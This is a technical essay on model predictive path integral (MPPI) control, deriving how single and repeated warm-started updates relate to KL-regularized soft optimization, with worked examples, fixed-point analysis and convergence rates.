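# How repeated and warm-started MPPI updates add up: from one exponential tilt toward hard optimization

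## One MPPI update and why it counts as soft optimization

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) controls a machine by random sampling. The controller keeps a plan, simulates many noisy variations of it, gives each variation a weight that falls exponentially with its cost, and moves the plan to the weighted average. It needs no derivatives, so it works with any simulator and any cost function, including a cost that jumps when a car touches a barrier. Engineers have used it to race a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, describes a four-legged robot that runs MPPI at 100 Hz and sometimes gets over a tall box by resting its body on the box, although nobody scripted that move.

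MPPI is a form of model predictive control, which plans over a receding horizon. At every control step, the controller reads the machine's current state, plans a sequence of controls for the next H steps, executes only the first, and then plans again from the new state. Replanning helps correct for disturbances and errors in the model, but the whole calculation has to finish within one control step, which is 25 milliseconds at 40 Hz.

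A planner that always returns the control sequence with the lowest cost is a hard optimizer. A single MPPI update is soft in the sense that it stops short of this by an amount we can calculate. The difference matters because the cost function and the model are both approximations, so the sequence with the lowest predicted cost may score well because of an error in one of them.

### Where the method came from

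Optimal control of a noisy system usually requires solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a nonlinear partial differential equation for the lowest expected cost attainable from each state. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which rules it out for most robots. In *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005), Kappen found a class of problems where the equation can be made linear. The control must act linearly on the dynamics, and its cost must be quadratic and small in the directions where noise is large. Writing the lowest expected cost as −λ log ψ then gives a linear equation for ψ. Its solution is the average of exp(−S/λ) over random trajectories, where S is the cost of a trajectory, so simulation can estimate it. In physics, −λ log ψ is a free energy, with λ in the place of temperature.

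The recipe that follows from this is simple enough to put in a sentence, and Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, did so: average the first random kicks of the simulated trajectories, weighted by how well each trajectory turned out. Most of MPPI is already there. (Patil traces the idea a little further back, to a Monte Carlo method that Itami proposed in the early 2000s by way of quantum mechanics.)

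*Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou, 2015) put the recipe inside a receding-horizon loop, ran the sampling in parallel on a graphics processor, and named the method. Its derivation still required the control to enter the dynamics linearly. *Information Theoretic MPC for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, Wagener and colleagues, 2017) dropped that requirement by deriving the update from information theory, which made it possible to plan with a neural network as the model. The fullest account is *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Williams, Drews and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2018), which reports more than 1,700 laps of the dirt track.

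### The update, step by step

Write the plan as U = (u₀, …, u_{H−1}), one control for each future step. One update goes as follows.

1. Draw N noise sequences ε¹, …, εᴺ from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and add each to the plan, so that Vⁿ = U + εⁿ.
2. Roll out each Vⁿ: feed it into the model from the current state, one control at a time, and record the states that follow.
3. Add up the cost along each trajectory. Call the total Sⁿ.
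4. Turn the costs into weights that sum to one: wⁿ = exp(−Sⁿ/λ) / Σₘ exp(−Sᵐ/λ).
5. Move the plan to the weighted average: U⁺ = Σₙ wⁿVⁿ = U + Σₙ wⁿεⁿ.

The controller then sends the first control to the motors and, in the usual design, keeps the rest of the plan as the starting point for the next control step.

Implementations subtract the lowest sampled cost from every cost before taking exponentials, which leaves the weights unchanged and keeps them from all rounding to zero. The driving controller of Williams and colleagues also smooths the averaged plan, because sampling noise would otherwise make the steering chatter. Many versions add a term to each cost that corrects for sampling around the current plan instead of around a fixed base distribution. This correction matters little for a single update from a fresh start.

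Most of the computing goes into the rollouts. The driving controller used 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds each at 40 Hz, so it queried its vehicle model about 4.8 million times a second. Graphics processors suit the method well because the trajectories don't depend on one another.

### The problem that the weights solve

The exponential weights that MPPI uses to favour low-cost samples are the exact solution to a particular optimization problem, and MPPI is soft because of how that problem is set up.

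Let p be the base distribution over control sequences. In the plain update above, p is the Gaussian around the current plan that the samples come from. Now suppose that one could pick any distribution q at all, and wanted sequences drawn from q to have low cost without q straying far from p. The standard measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log( q(V) / p(V) ) ],

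the average, under q, of the log of how much more density q puts on a sequence than p does. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It isn't a true distance, since KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) generally differ. The problem is then to choose q so as to minimize

E_q[S(V)] + λ KL(q‖p).

Moving one nat away from the base distribution is worthwhile only if it lowers the cost by at least the temperature λ.

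The solution is the exponential tilt of p, meaning the base distribution reweighted by exp(−S/λ) and normalized:

q\*(V) = exp(−S(V)/λ) p(V) / η, with η = E_p[exp(−S(V)/λ)].

To see that nothing does better, take logarithms and solve for the cost: S(V) = −λ log(q\*(V)/p(V)) − λ log η. Put this into the objective and the terms in p cancel, which leaves

E_q[S(V)] + λ KL(q‖p) = λ KL(q‖q\*) − λ log η.

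The last term does not depend on q. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when q equals q\*. So the tilt is the unique minimizer, and any other distribution raises the objective by exactly λ times its KL divergence from the tilt. Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, and Williams and colleagues derive it with Jensen's inequality.

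The minimum value, F = −λ log E_p[exp(−S/λ)], is the free energy. It also gives the distance that the tilt has travelled. Since the minimum equals the tilt's expected cost plus λ times its divergence,

KL(q\*‖p) = (F − E_{q\*}[S]) / λ.

The controller can estimate both quantities on the right from samples it has already drawn. *Soft MPCritic* (2026), for instance, estimates the free energy from the average of the same unnormalized weights it uses to update the plan.

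The original papers use some terms differently. Williams and colleagues call λ the "inverse temperature", although it behaves as a temperature. They also define free energy without the factor −λ, so theirs rises when the free energy defined here falls.

### High and low temperature in numbers

A toy calculation shows the effect of λ. Suppose the plan is a single steering value, now at 0, and the controller draws three samples at +0.6, −0.2 and −0.4 with costs 1, 2 and 4. A real controller would need far more samples. These three average zero, so any movement of the plan comes from the weights. The base distribution here is the three samples, weighted equally.

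| λ | Weights on costs 1, 2, 4 | Plan moves by | Expected cost | KL from equal weights | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 1.098 | 1.110 |
| 1 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 0.357 | 1.365 | 0.385 | 1.750 |
| 10 | 0.378, 0.342, 0.280 | 0.046 | 2.182 | 0.007 | 2.257 |
| 100 | 0.338, 0.334, 0.328 | 0.005 | 2.318 | 0.000 | 2.326 |

The row for λ = 1 is a convenient check on the algebra: 1.365 plus 1 times 0.385 is 1.750, the free energy.

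At λ = 0.1 the lowest-cost sample gets almost all the weight, so the update is practically random shooting, which draws many sequences and keeps the best. The divergence is almost log 3, about 1.099, the maximum for three samples. At λ = 100 the costs barely affect the weights, and the plan stays where it was. Honda states the same limits for the exact tilt, which concentrates on the actions that minimize the cost as λ goes to zero and returns to the base distribution as λ goes to infinity. When λ is near zero, however, the exact tilt can find the global minimum however far away it is, because a Gaussian gives every sequence some density, whereas a controller with N samples can only return the best of its N draws.

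Low temperatures also need more samples, because a sharply peaked tilt depends on the few samples that happen to have low cost. Honda advises that a small λ makes the controller pursue low cost more aggressively but somewhat less robust to disturbances, and that λ has to be tuned for each application.

The spread of the base distribution matters too. Kappen illustrates this with a spider that can get home by crossing a narrow bridge or walking around a lake. The spider should take the bridge when sober, but when it is drunk it sways at random and will probably fall in, so the longer route is better. Only the noise differs between the two cases. In MPPI the noise is partly a design choice. Σ sets how far from the current plan the controller samples, and a tight Σ keeps the tilted distribution close to that plan even at a fairly low temperature.

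### From the tilt to a plan

So far the optimum is a distribution, possibly with a very odd shape, and the controller cannot draw from it directly. MPPI never does. It looks instead for the Gaussian that best matches the tilt, with the covariance held at Σ, so that only the mean m is free. "Best" here means the smallest KL(q\*‖N(m, Σ)), and the only part of that expression which depends on m is

½ E_{q\*}[(V − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (V − m)].

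This is an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution is the mean of the tilt, m = E_{q\*}[V]. Step 5 of the algorithm estimates that mean by averaging samples from the base Gaussian, weighted by exp(−S/λ). *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation--Maximization* (2026) derives the same closed form by treating the update as a weighted maximum-likelihood fit.

Fixing the covariance and minimizing KL(q\*‖N(m, Σ)) both simplify the update. Honda notes that with a free covariance, a single round of sampling and averaging is no longer enough and the fit needs iteration. Reversing the divergence to KL(N(m, Σ)‖q\*) makes the problem non-convex. Williams and colleagues chose the convex version because step sizes for a gradient method are hard to tune on a moving vehicle.

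The fit loses the tilt's shape. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and swerving left and swerving right have equal cost. The tilt then has two peaks with almost nothing between them, and its mean points at the obstacle. Low expected cost under the tilt therefore does not guarantee low cost for the plan that MPPI adopts. Honda lists this as a danger of the plain method. In the neural-network paper, Williams and colleagues concede that matching the mean might not be enough when the tilt has several peaks, but they report no sign of trouble in their tests, which included flying a simulated quadrotor through a field of obstacles. The two views are compatible, because exact ties rarely last. As the robot gets closer, random fluctuations favour one side, and the distribution collapses to a single peak. Honda worries that in a fast-changing scene this may happen too late.

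The distance from the base distribution survives the fit much better, as a short calculation shows. It assumes exact expectations instead of samples, and a base Gaussian with the same covariance Σ as the fitted one. The log of the ratio between two such Gaussians is linear in V, so its average under the tilt depends only on the tilt's mean, and the fitted Gaussian has that same mean. Writing Δ = m − U for the change in the plan, this gives

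KL(q\*‖p) = KL(q\*‖N(m, Σ)) + ½ Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ.

The last term is the KL divergence of the new sampling distribution from the old one. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the re-centred Gaussian is never further from the base than the tilted distribution is. In the toy example, with λ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the re-centred Gaussian is about 0.26 nats from the base, compared with 0.385 for the tilted distribution.

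These figures describe distributions, but the controller sends only the mean. Williams and colleagues assume that the low-level servos track their targets with Gaussian error of covariance Σ, so the input that reaches the car is a draw from the distribution. On hardware that tracks its commands exactly, the divergence is better read as the size of the change in the plan, in units of the sampling noise.

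### One update and many

A single MPPI update has a base distribution, a temperature that sets how strongly departures from it are penalized, and a divergence from it that the controller can estimate as it runs. Arguments for the safety of mild optimizers rely on this kind of limit on how far the optimizer departs from its base distribution.

Many deployed controllers repeat the update K times within each control step, each time drawing fresh samples around the plan from the previous repetition. Nearly all start each control step from the previous step's plan. With K = 10 at 40 Hz, the plan is updated 400 times per second. Each update may be a small change justified by the improvement it brings, but after 400 of them the plan may still be far from where it started.

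The literature gives two accounts of what repeated updates do. In the neural-network paper, Williams and colleagues write that iteration serves only to improve the Monte Carlo estimate, and that with a perfect estimate one step would be enough. If so, the four hundred updates all aim at the same tilt of the same base, and the distance travelled stays at its single-update value however long the controller runs. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) treats the same update as one gradient step on the free energy, viewed as a function of the plan. Gradient descent continues as long as there is a slope, and the base moves with each step. Each account is correct for a different version of the algorithm, and the versions differ in the correction term.

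## When re-centring changes the target and when it does not

Repeated updates compound only if the base distribution moves with the plan. The driving controller of Williams and colleagues has a parameter that sets how closely the base follows the plan, and they chose a value that makes it follow almost completely.

### Sampling around the plan without moving the base

The usual fixed base is a Gaussian around zero input, which describes a machine whose controller commands nothing while noise still reaches the motors. Sampling from it directly wastes most of the samples. For example, a race car given random inputs around zero steering and zero throttle will rarely take a corner well. MPPI therefore samples around the current plan U. If the designer still wants a tilt of the zero-input base, the weights must correct for the change in sampling distribution.

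Importance sampling does this. It estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another, by multiplying each sample's weight by the ratio of the two densities. Here the base is p = N(0, Σ) and the samples come from q = N(U, Σ), so

log( p(V) / q(V) ) = −½ VᵀΣ⁻¹V + ½ (V − U)ᵀΣ⁻¹(V − U) = −UᵀΣ⁻¹V + ½ UᵀΣ⁻¹U.

The last term is the same for every sample and cancels when the weights are normalized. That leaves the weight that Williams and colleagues derive for the driving controller:

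w(V) ∝ exp( −[ S(V) + λ UᵀΣ⁻¹V ] / λ ).

The correction term λUᵀΣ⁻¹V raises the cost of samples that go further in the plan's own direction, because sampling around the plan produces too many of them.

With exact expectations, the update is now

U⁺ = ∫ V exp(−S(V)/λ) p(V) dV / ∫ exp(−S(V)/λ) p(V) dV.

Because the sampling density q cancels, the update returns the same plan whatever the starting plan, and repeating it changes nothing.

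A single control u with cost S = h(u − u\*)²/2 shows the cancellation, where u\* minimizes the cost and h is the curvature. In the exponent, the Gaussian around U contributes +Uu/σ² and the correction contributes −Uu/σ². These terms cancel, leaving a Gaussian whose mean, u\*·hσ²/(λ + hσ²), does not depend on the starting plan U.

Repetition still helps a controller with finitely many samples, sometimes a lot. Suppose hσ² = λ and N = 1,200. A standard measure of efficiency divides N by the average squared ratio of the target density to the sampling density. By this measure, the 1,200 samples are equivalent to about 1,040 independent draws from the tilt if the plan already sits at the tilt's mean, but to between two and three if the plan is three noise standard deviations away. Even a poor first estimate is usually closer to the target than the starting plan was, so samples around it are far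 more useful. This is the case in which iteration only improves the Monte Carlo estimate, as the neural-network paper claims.

The original MPPI paper shows how much the estimate can matter when the target stays fixed. Williams and colleagues also widen the sampling noise, multiplying its variance by a factor ν, and extend the correction with a penalty on large perturbations so that the target remains a tilt of the uncontrolled machine's distribution. They varied ν between 1 and 1,500 in a test where a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. With ν = 1, the machine's natural noise, the controller never got the pole up because its samples never came near the target, which in theory was the same as in the successful runs.

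The correction stops the pressure from growing with repetition, but a single tilt from a fixed base can already be extreme. The cart in that test has natural noise of 0.01 and a control-cost weight of 1, so the theory's link between noise and control cost sets λ to 0.0001. Holding the control at 1 for one second then takes the cart 5,000 nats from its uncontrolled base but adds only 0.5 to the cost. (Both figures are calculated from the published settings.)

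Williams and colleagues call the corrected update "globally optimal (in an information theoretic sense)" when the expectation is exact, and attribute apparent local optima to insufficient sampling. Homburger, Messerer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings*, agree that the correction leaves the expectation unchanged. But they object to a stronger reading of "optimal", because the update finds the Gaussian that best matches the tilt, which generally isn't the one with the lowest expected cost. They regard the link between the two as a heuristic.

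Their own algorithm repeats the update with the full correction, and its plan keeps moving because they shrink λ and Σ together. In their two-step numerical example, both halve at each iteration, so by the tenth they are at 1/512 of their starting values. The lower temperature and narrower base define a new target each time. If λ and Σ stayed constant, exact repetition would leave the plan where the first update put it.

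### Letting the base follow the plan

With the base at zero, λ sets both how sharply the weights favour low-cost samples and, because it multiplies the correction term, how heavily control effort is penalised. Aggressive driving needs a small penalty on control effort and therefore a low λ. But at a low λ almost every sample gets a weight of zero, and Williams and colleagues report that the plan then oscillates between solutions instead of converging.

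To separate the two jobs, they move the base to α times the current plan, with α between 0 and 1. The derivation is the same as before, except that the gap between the sampling mean and the base mean is now (1 − α)U. The weights become

w(V) ∝ exp( −[ S(V) + γ UᵀΣ⁻¹V ] / λ ), with γ = λ(1 − α).

A designer can now choose λ to suit the sampler and γ to suit the task. At α = 0, the base distribution is again centred on zero input and the correction is applied in full. At α = 1, the correction vanishes, so the weights depend only on cost and every update tilts the Gaussian around the last plan.

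Williams and colleagues interpret α = 1 as penalizing how far the new plan departs from the previous one, which is useful for smooth motion. An intermediate α is then a compromise between smoothness and low energy. This interpretation is right for a single update, but over many updates the penalty restarts from zero each time the plan moves. At α = 1, it therefore limits the length of each step but not the sum of the steps.

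### Where repeated updates settle

The quadratic cost makes it possible to calculate where the updates end up. The assumptions are one control, exact expectations, constant σ², and a problem that does not change between updates. The base is now N(αU, σ²). Multiplying it by exp(−h(u − u\*)²/(2λ)) gives another Gaussian, whose mean is the new plan:

U⁺ = (λαU + hσ²u\*) / (λ + hσ²).

At a fixed point U⁺ equals U. Solving for it, and writing γ for λ(1 − α), gives

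U∞ = u\* · hσ² / (γ + hσ²).

A single tilt of the zero-input base at temperature λ has mean u\*·hσ²/(λ + hσ²). The fixed point has the same form with γ in place of λ. Repeating the update therefore leads to the plan that a single tilt would give at temperature γ, even though every update computes its weights with λ.

The table takes hσ² = λ and starts the plan at zero. Plans are fractions of u\*.

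| α | γ | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.5λ | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.656 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.1λ | 0.500 | 0.725 | 0.826 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 1.000 |

All four controllers make the same first update, so testing one update from a fresh start cannot distinguish them. They differ in where the plan stops after repeated updates. At α = 0, it moves halfway to the lowest-cost control and stays there. At α = 1, it moves all the way, with none of the pull towards zero that softened the first update.

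The fixed point is also the exact minimizer of

h(u − u\*)²/2 + γu²/(2σ²),

the original cost plus a charge for control effort. So γ does the job that Williams and colleagues gave it. The less obvious consequence concerns λ. If a designer holds γ constant and raises λ, each update becomes gentler but the destination stays the same. In this example λ affects only the speed of the approach, at a rate that the next section works out for α = 1.

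For the driving experiments, Williams and colleagues set λ = 12.5 and γ = 0.1, which implies α = 0.992. If the quadratic model applied, repeated updates would move toward the plan given by a single tilt at a temperature 125 times lower than the one used in the weights. With hσ² = λ, the first update would cover half the distance to u\*, and the fixed point would lie 99% of the way there. The control problem changes as the car moves, so these numbers describe the direction of the drift more than any plan the car followed.

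### Costs that are not quadratic

For a general cost, the free energy gives the fixed points. Write it as a function of where the base is centred:

F(m) = −λ log E[ exp(−S(V)/λ) ], with V drawn from N(m, Σ).

Only the Gaussian density depends on m, and the gradient of its logarithm is Σ⁻¹(V − m). Differentiating therefore gives

∇F(m) = −λ Σ⁻¹ ( M(m) − m ),

where M(m) is the mean of the tilted distribution. The cost itself need not be differentiable, because the Gaussian averaging smooths it. Since the update sets U⁺ = M(αU), it follows that

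U⁺ = αU − (1/λ) Σ ∇F(αU).

Setting U⁺ = U and rearranging gives the fixed-point condition:

γ Σ⁻¹U = −∇F(αU).

The left side pulls the plan back towards zero input, and the right side is the downhill slope of the smoothed cost. At α = 0 the slope is always evaluated at zero input, so the equation has exactly one solution for any cost. At α = 1 the pull disappears, and any plan where the free energy is flat is a solution. The update is then the gradient step described in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*.

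Between the two ends, the update may have one fixed point or several. In one dimension, the derivative of the new plan with respect to the old one is α times the variance of the tilted distribution, divided by σ². If this derivative stays below some constant less than 1 everywhere, repeated updates converge to the same plan from any start. A quadratic cost always meets this condition because the tilted distribution is narrower than the base distribution. A cost with two good regions far apart can make the tilted distribution much wider than the base, and then the result depends on the starting plan.

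Consider again an obstacle straight ahead, this time with two equally good narrow gaps at steering values +1 and −1. Anything else hits something and costs so much that its weight is zero. Let the noise standard deviation be 0.5. The tilted distribution sits entirely on the two gaps, in proportion to the base density at each, and its mean works out as

U⁺ = tanh(αU/σ²) = tanh(4αU).

With α = 0, the update always returns zero, and the plan points at the obstacle. With α = 0.5, a plan that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 over successive updates and settles at 0.96. A plan that starts at −0.1 settles at −0.96. Zero is still a fixed point, but after any small disturbance the updates move the plan away from it.

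So a base that follows the plan can keep MPPI from averaging two good options into a bad one. But the result then depends on the starting plan, even with infinitely many samples, and the claim of global optimality no longer applies to the repeated update. The example also shows a limit of treating γ as a temperature. A single tilt of the zero-input base has mean zero here at every temperature, so no temperature reproduces the plan that the repeated updates reach.

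### What published controllers do

Published controllers fall near both ends of the range. The table includes two not used in the argument so far. *Biased-MPPI* (Trevisan and Alonso-Mora, 2024) deliberately removes the correction, and AutoMPC is an open-source control library with an MPPI controller. The driving controller's α and the cart-pole's λ come from the calculations above.

| Controller | Base for each update | α | Temperature settings |
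|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, 2015 | Uncontrolled machine | 0 | λ = 0.0001 for the cart-pole |
| Homburger and colleagues | Zero input | 0 | λ and Σ halve at each iteration |
| Williams and colleagues, driving | Just short of the current plan | 0.992 | λ = 12.5, γ = 0.1 |
| Honda, tutorial | Previous plan | 1 | Usually a fixed, hand-tuned λ |
| Trevisan and Alonso-Mora | Sampling distribution | 1 for most samples | λ changes online |
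| AutoMPC | Apparently zero input | Apparently 0 | λ = 1, σ² = 1 by default |

The driving controller still draws under 1% of its samples from a Gaussian centred on zero input, so that it can recover when a bump in the track makes the old plan useless. Williams and colleagues point out that these samples leave the estimate unbiased as long as they carry the proper importance weight. They need a different weight from the other samples because they come from a different Gaussian, but the printed algorithm adds the same γ term to both. The algorithm also uses α for the share of reset samples, so anyone copying parameters from the paper needs to check which α is meant.

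The correction does not appear in Honda's tutorial because he centres the base on the previous solution and also samples from there. The ratio of densities is therefore 1, and a plain softmax of the costs is the exact weight. This is a consistent derivation of one update, and a reader who builds a controller from it and runs the three steps in a loop gets α = 1.

Trevisan and Alonso-Mora arrive at the same weights from the corrected version. Their complaint is that the density ratio restricts the choice of sampling distribution. It brings in terms that λ does not control when the sampling variance differs from the machine's natural variance, and it becomes awkward for distributions with several peaks. They redefine the cost as

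S̃(V) = S(V) + λ log( p(V) / q_s(V) ),

where q_s is any sampling distribution the designer likes. Tilting p by this new cost gives exp(−S/λ) q_s(V), because p cancels. The weight of each sample is then simply exp(−S/λ), and the KL penalty measures distance from q_s instead of p. They are open about the trade, and describe the result as biased towards the sampling distribution.

This lets them mix in control sequences from other controllers. In their first experiment, a simulated motor has to swing up a pendulum and hold its arm at a target angle. Three simple controllers each contribute one control sequence per step: one pumps energy into the swing, one balances the pendulum, and one balances it while tracking the target angle. The other samples come from the usual Gaussian around the previous plan. Over 50 swing-ups with randomly perturbed model parameters, this mixture consistently achieved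 lower total cost than both standard MPPI and a rule that switched between the three simple controllers.

When the update is repeated, most of q_s follows the last plan, so that part of the base moves just as it does at α = 1. The three suggested sequences don't depend on the last plan in the same way, and they can move the controller away from a bad plan. But their purpose is to offer lower-cost trajectories, and they don't necessarily keep the plan near zero input. Trevisan and Alonso-Mora note that a designer can include an input cost directly in S. In the quadratic example, adding γu²/(2σ²) to the cost at α = 1 gives the same fixed point as keeping the correction with weight γ.

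Their controller also adjusts λ as it runs. It subtracts the lowest sampled cost, then sums the unnormalized weights to get a rough count of the samples with significant weight. In the pendulum experiment, it lowers λ by 10% when this count exceeds 5 and raises λ by 20% when the count drops below 2. If the sampled costs become more alike as the plan improves, the count rises and the rule lowers λ. This keeps the weight concentrated on the lowest-cost samples, whereas a constant λ would let it spread out.

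According to AutoMPC's documentation, a higher λ "increases the cost of control noise". This is true with the full correction, because γ then equals λ; without the correction, raising λ would only flatten the weights. The documentation also says that smaller values generally work better. A user who follows this advice sharpens the weights and also reduces the penalty on control effort, which is the coupling that α was meant to remove.

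AutoMPC's developers worked from pytorch_mppi, a widely used package. The basic example on PyPI's *Model Predictive Path Integral (MPPI) implemented in pytorch* page sets a noise covariance and a single λ, with no separate γ. This fits either end of the range, but given AutoMPC's description of λ, code derived from pytorch_mppi more likely applies the full correction.

In reinforcement learning, the name MPPI covers planners that differ more from the original. Honda cites work by Hansen and colleagues (2022) in which a learned policy supplies the base, so the tilt penalizes distance from what the policy would have done. The MPPI planner in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, runs for a chosen number of optimization steps and uses the best candidates at each step to update both the mean and the standard deviation of its Gaussian. Because the standard deviation changes, the fixed-point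 formula for constant σ² does not apply.

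## How fast repeated updates approach the optimum

Without the correction term, repeated updates stop changing the plan only where the gradient of the free energy is zero. How fast they get there depends mainly on the ratio of the tilted distribution's variance to the sampling noise's variance. One update covers most of the remaining distance when the tilted distribution is much narrower than the noise, but only a small fraction when it is almost as wide, because the costs then barely separate good samples from bad ones.

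The results below assume α = 1, a constant Σ, exact expectations and a control problem that does not change between updates.

### Why every update goes downhill

At α = 1, the update is the gradient step on the free energy from the previous section:

U⁺ = U − (1/λ) Σ ∇F(U).

The step multiplies the slope by the matrix Σ/λ, called a preconditioner, so the plan moves further in directions where the controller samples more widely. The step size, which usually needs tuning, is always 1. This isn't obviously safe, because a gradient step that is too long can overshoot a minimum and end at a higher value than it started.

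*Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* gives a condition that makes it safe. Measured in the units that the preconditioner sets, the curvature of the free energy is

I − Σ^(−1/2) C Σ^(−1/2),

where C is the covariance of the tilted distribution. In one dimension this is 1 minus the ratio of variances. Let L be the largest absolute value that this curvature takes, over all plans and all directions. A step of size η lowers the free energy whenever η is below 2/L, so the MPPI step of 1 needs L below 2.

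To turn this into a design rule, suppose that the feasible plans lie in a bounded set of diameter D and that the controller gives infeasible samples zero weight. A distribution on an interval of length D has a variance of at most D²/4, which it reaches when half its mass is at each end. The ratio of variances is then at most D²/4 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. So L stays below 2 if that eigenvalue is larger than D²/12, which means the controller should not sample too narrowly compared with the range of feasible plans. The published rule also includes equality, which is strictly a borderline case.

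For a single control limited to between −1 and 1, D is 2 and the rule gives a reasonable noise standard deviation of about 0.58. The rule is useless for a long plan. The driving controller of Williams and colleagues plans 100 steps of steering and throttle. If each of those controls runs from −1 to 1, the feasible plans form a 200-dimensional box with a diameter of 28.3, and the rule gives a standard deviation of 8.2. Fewer than one sample in 10²⁰⁰ would land inside the box.

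Fortunately the rule is sufficient but not necessary. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation--Maximization* proves that the exact update lowers the free energy for any fixed Σ. The argument needs only two facts from the first section. The free energy F(U) is the minimum over q of E_q[S] + λ KL(q‖N(U, Σ)), and the tilt q\* attains it. Now move the base to U⁺ but keep q\* as it was. The expected cost stays the same, and the divergence of q\* from the base falls by exactly ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the change in the plan. Choosing the best q for the new base can only lower the total further. Therefore

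F(U) − F(U⁺) ≥ (λ/2) ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

The right side is λ times the KL divergence of the new sampling distribution from the old one. So every update that moves the plan also lowers the free energy, and a large move guarantees a large drop. (The published bound uses the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For a Gaussian, the same proof gives this slightly sharper form.)

The two analyses differ because L is an absolute value. Where the tilt is wider than the noise, the curvature is negative, and a strongly negative curvature makes L large. But negative curvature cannot cause an overshoot, because it means the free energy falls faster than a linear estimate from its slope. Positive curvature can, but it never exceeds 1 because a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so a step size of 1 is always short enough to avoid overshooting.

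Expectation–maximization, which gives the second paper its name, is a standard statistical method for fitting a model when some of the data are missing. Here we suppose that the event "the plan was optimal" has been observed, and that a control sequence with cost S produces this event with probability exp(−(S − S\*)/λ), where S\* is the lowest possible cost. The control sequence is the missing data. The expectation step computes the distribution over control sequences given the event, which is the tilted distribution. The maximization step is the Gaussian refit from the first section. The procedure increases the log-likelihood, which equals −F/λ plus a constant.

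Under this reading, established theory shows that the likelihood rises at every update unless the plan is already at a stationary point, and that any plan the updates keep returning to must be stationary. The proof assumes that the cost grows without limit as the controls get large, but not that the cost or the dynamics are differentiable.

Lowering the free energy at every update guarantees little about speed. The total decrease cannot exceed the gap between the starting free energy and its minimum, so at least one of K updates must lower it by no more than that gap divided by K. This gives the 1/K rate proved for the squared slope in the gradient-descent analysis. Convergence is much faster close to a well-shaped minimum of the free energy, where each update multiplies the distance to the minimum by a constant factor below 1. In the slowest direction, that factor is the largest eigenvalue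 of CΣ⁻¹, which in one dimension is again the ratio of variances.

### The quadratic case in full

For a single control with cost h(u − u\*)²/2, the ratio is the same everywhere. The tilt has variance λσ²/(λ + hσ²), so

r = λ/(λ + hσ²),

and the update formula from the previous section, with α = 1, reduces to

U⁺ − u\* = r (U − u\*).

Each update multiplies the distance to the optimum by r, so after k updates the distance is r^k times its initial value. The excess cost is proportional to the square of the distance, so it falls to r^(2k) times its initial value.

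The same update can be written as U⁺ = U − S′(U)/(h + λ/σ²). Newton's method divides the slope of the cost by its curvature h and reaches the minimum of a quadratic in one step. MPPI adds λ/σ² to the curvature, which shortens the step. As λ falls or σ grows, the extra term shrinks toward zero and a single update approaches a full Newton step.

How hard would one update have to optimize to match k of them? A single tilt at temperature λ′ leaves λ′/(λ′ + hσ²) of the distance. Setting this equal to r^k gives

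λ′ = hσ² / (r^(−k) − 1).

With hσ² = λ, the distance halves at each update, and k updates match one tilt at λ/(2^k − 1).

By comparison, a controller that did not refit a Gaussian of fixed width after each tilt could use the tilted distribution itself as the next base and multiply it by exp(−S/λ) again. After k rounds the total factor would be exp(−kS/λ), which is equivalent to one tilt at temperature λ/k. With hσ² = λ, this leaves 1/(1 + k) of the initial distance to the optimum.

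| k | Distance left, repeated MPPI | Same as one tilt at | Distance left, k exact tilts | Same as one tilt at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | λ | 0.500 | λ |
| 2 | 0.250 | λ/3 | 0.333 | λ/2 |
| 6 | 0.016 | λ/63 | 0.143 | λ/6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | λ/1023 | 0.091 | λ/10 |

After ten rounds, the plain MPPI iteration is about a hundred times closer to the optimum than ten exact tilts, even though each round only approximates one. Tilting a Gaussian by a quadratic cost gives another Gaussian. The refit keeps that Gaussian's mean exactly and changes only its width, so the difference in speed comes from the width.

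Each exact tilt narrows the distribution, and after k rounds the variance has fallen from σ² to σ²/(1 + k). A narrower distribution moves less under the next tilt because it has very little density far from its centre. The tenth exact tilt therefore closes only an eleventh of the remaining gap to the optimum. MPPI restores the variance to σ² before every update, so its tenth update closes half the remaining gap, just as the first did. Exact tilting is like a running average, in which each new observation counts for less, while MPPI is like exponential smoothing, in which the newest observation always has the same weight.

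The equivalent temperatures describe the mean of the distribution, not its spread. One tilt at λ/1023 leaves a Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ/32, while the sampling distribution after ten MPPI updates still has a standard deviation of σ. If the machine executes the plan exactly, those ten updates reduce the plan's excess cost to about a millionth of its initial value. If noise of variance σ² reaches the motors, it adds an expected cost of hσ²/2 no matter how many updates the controller makes.

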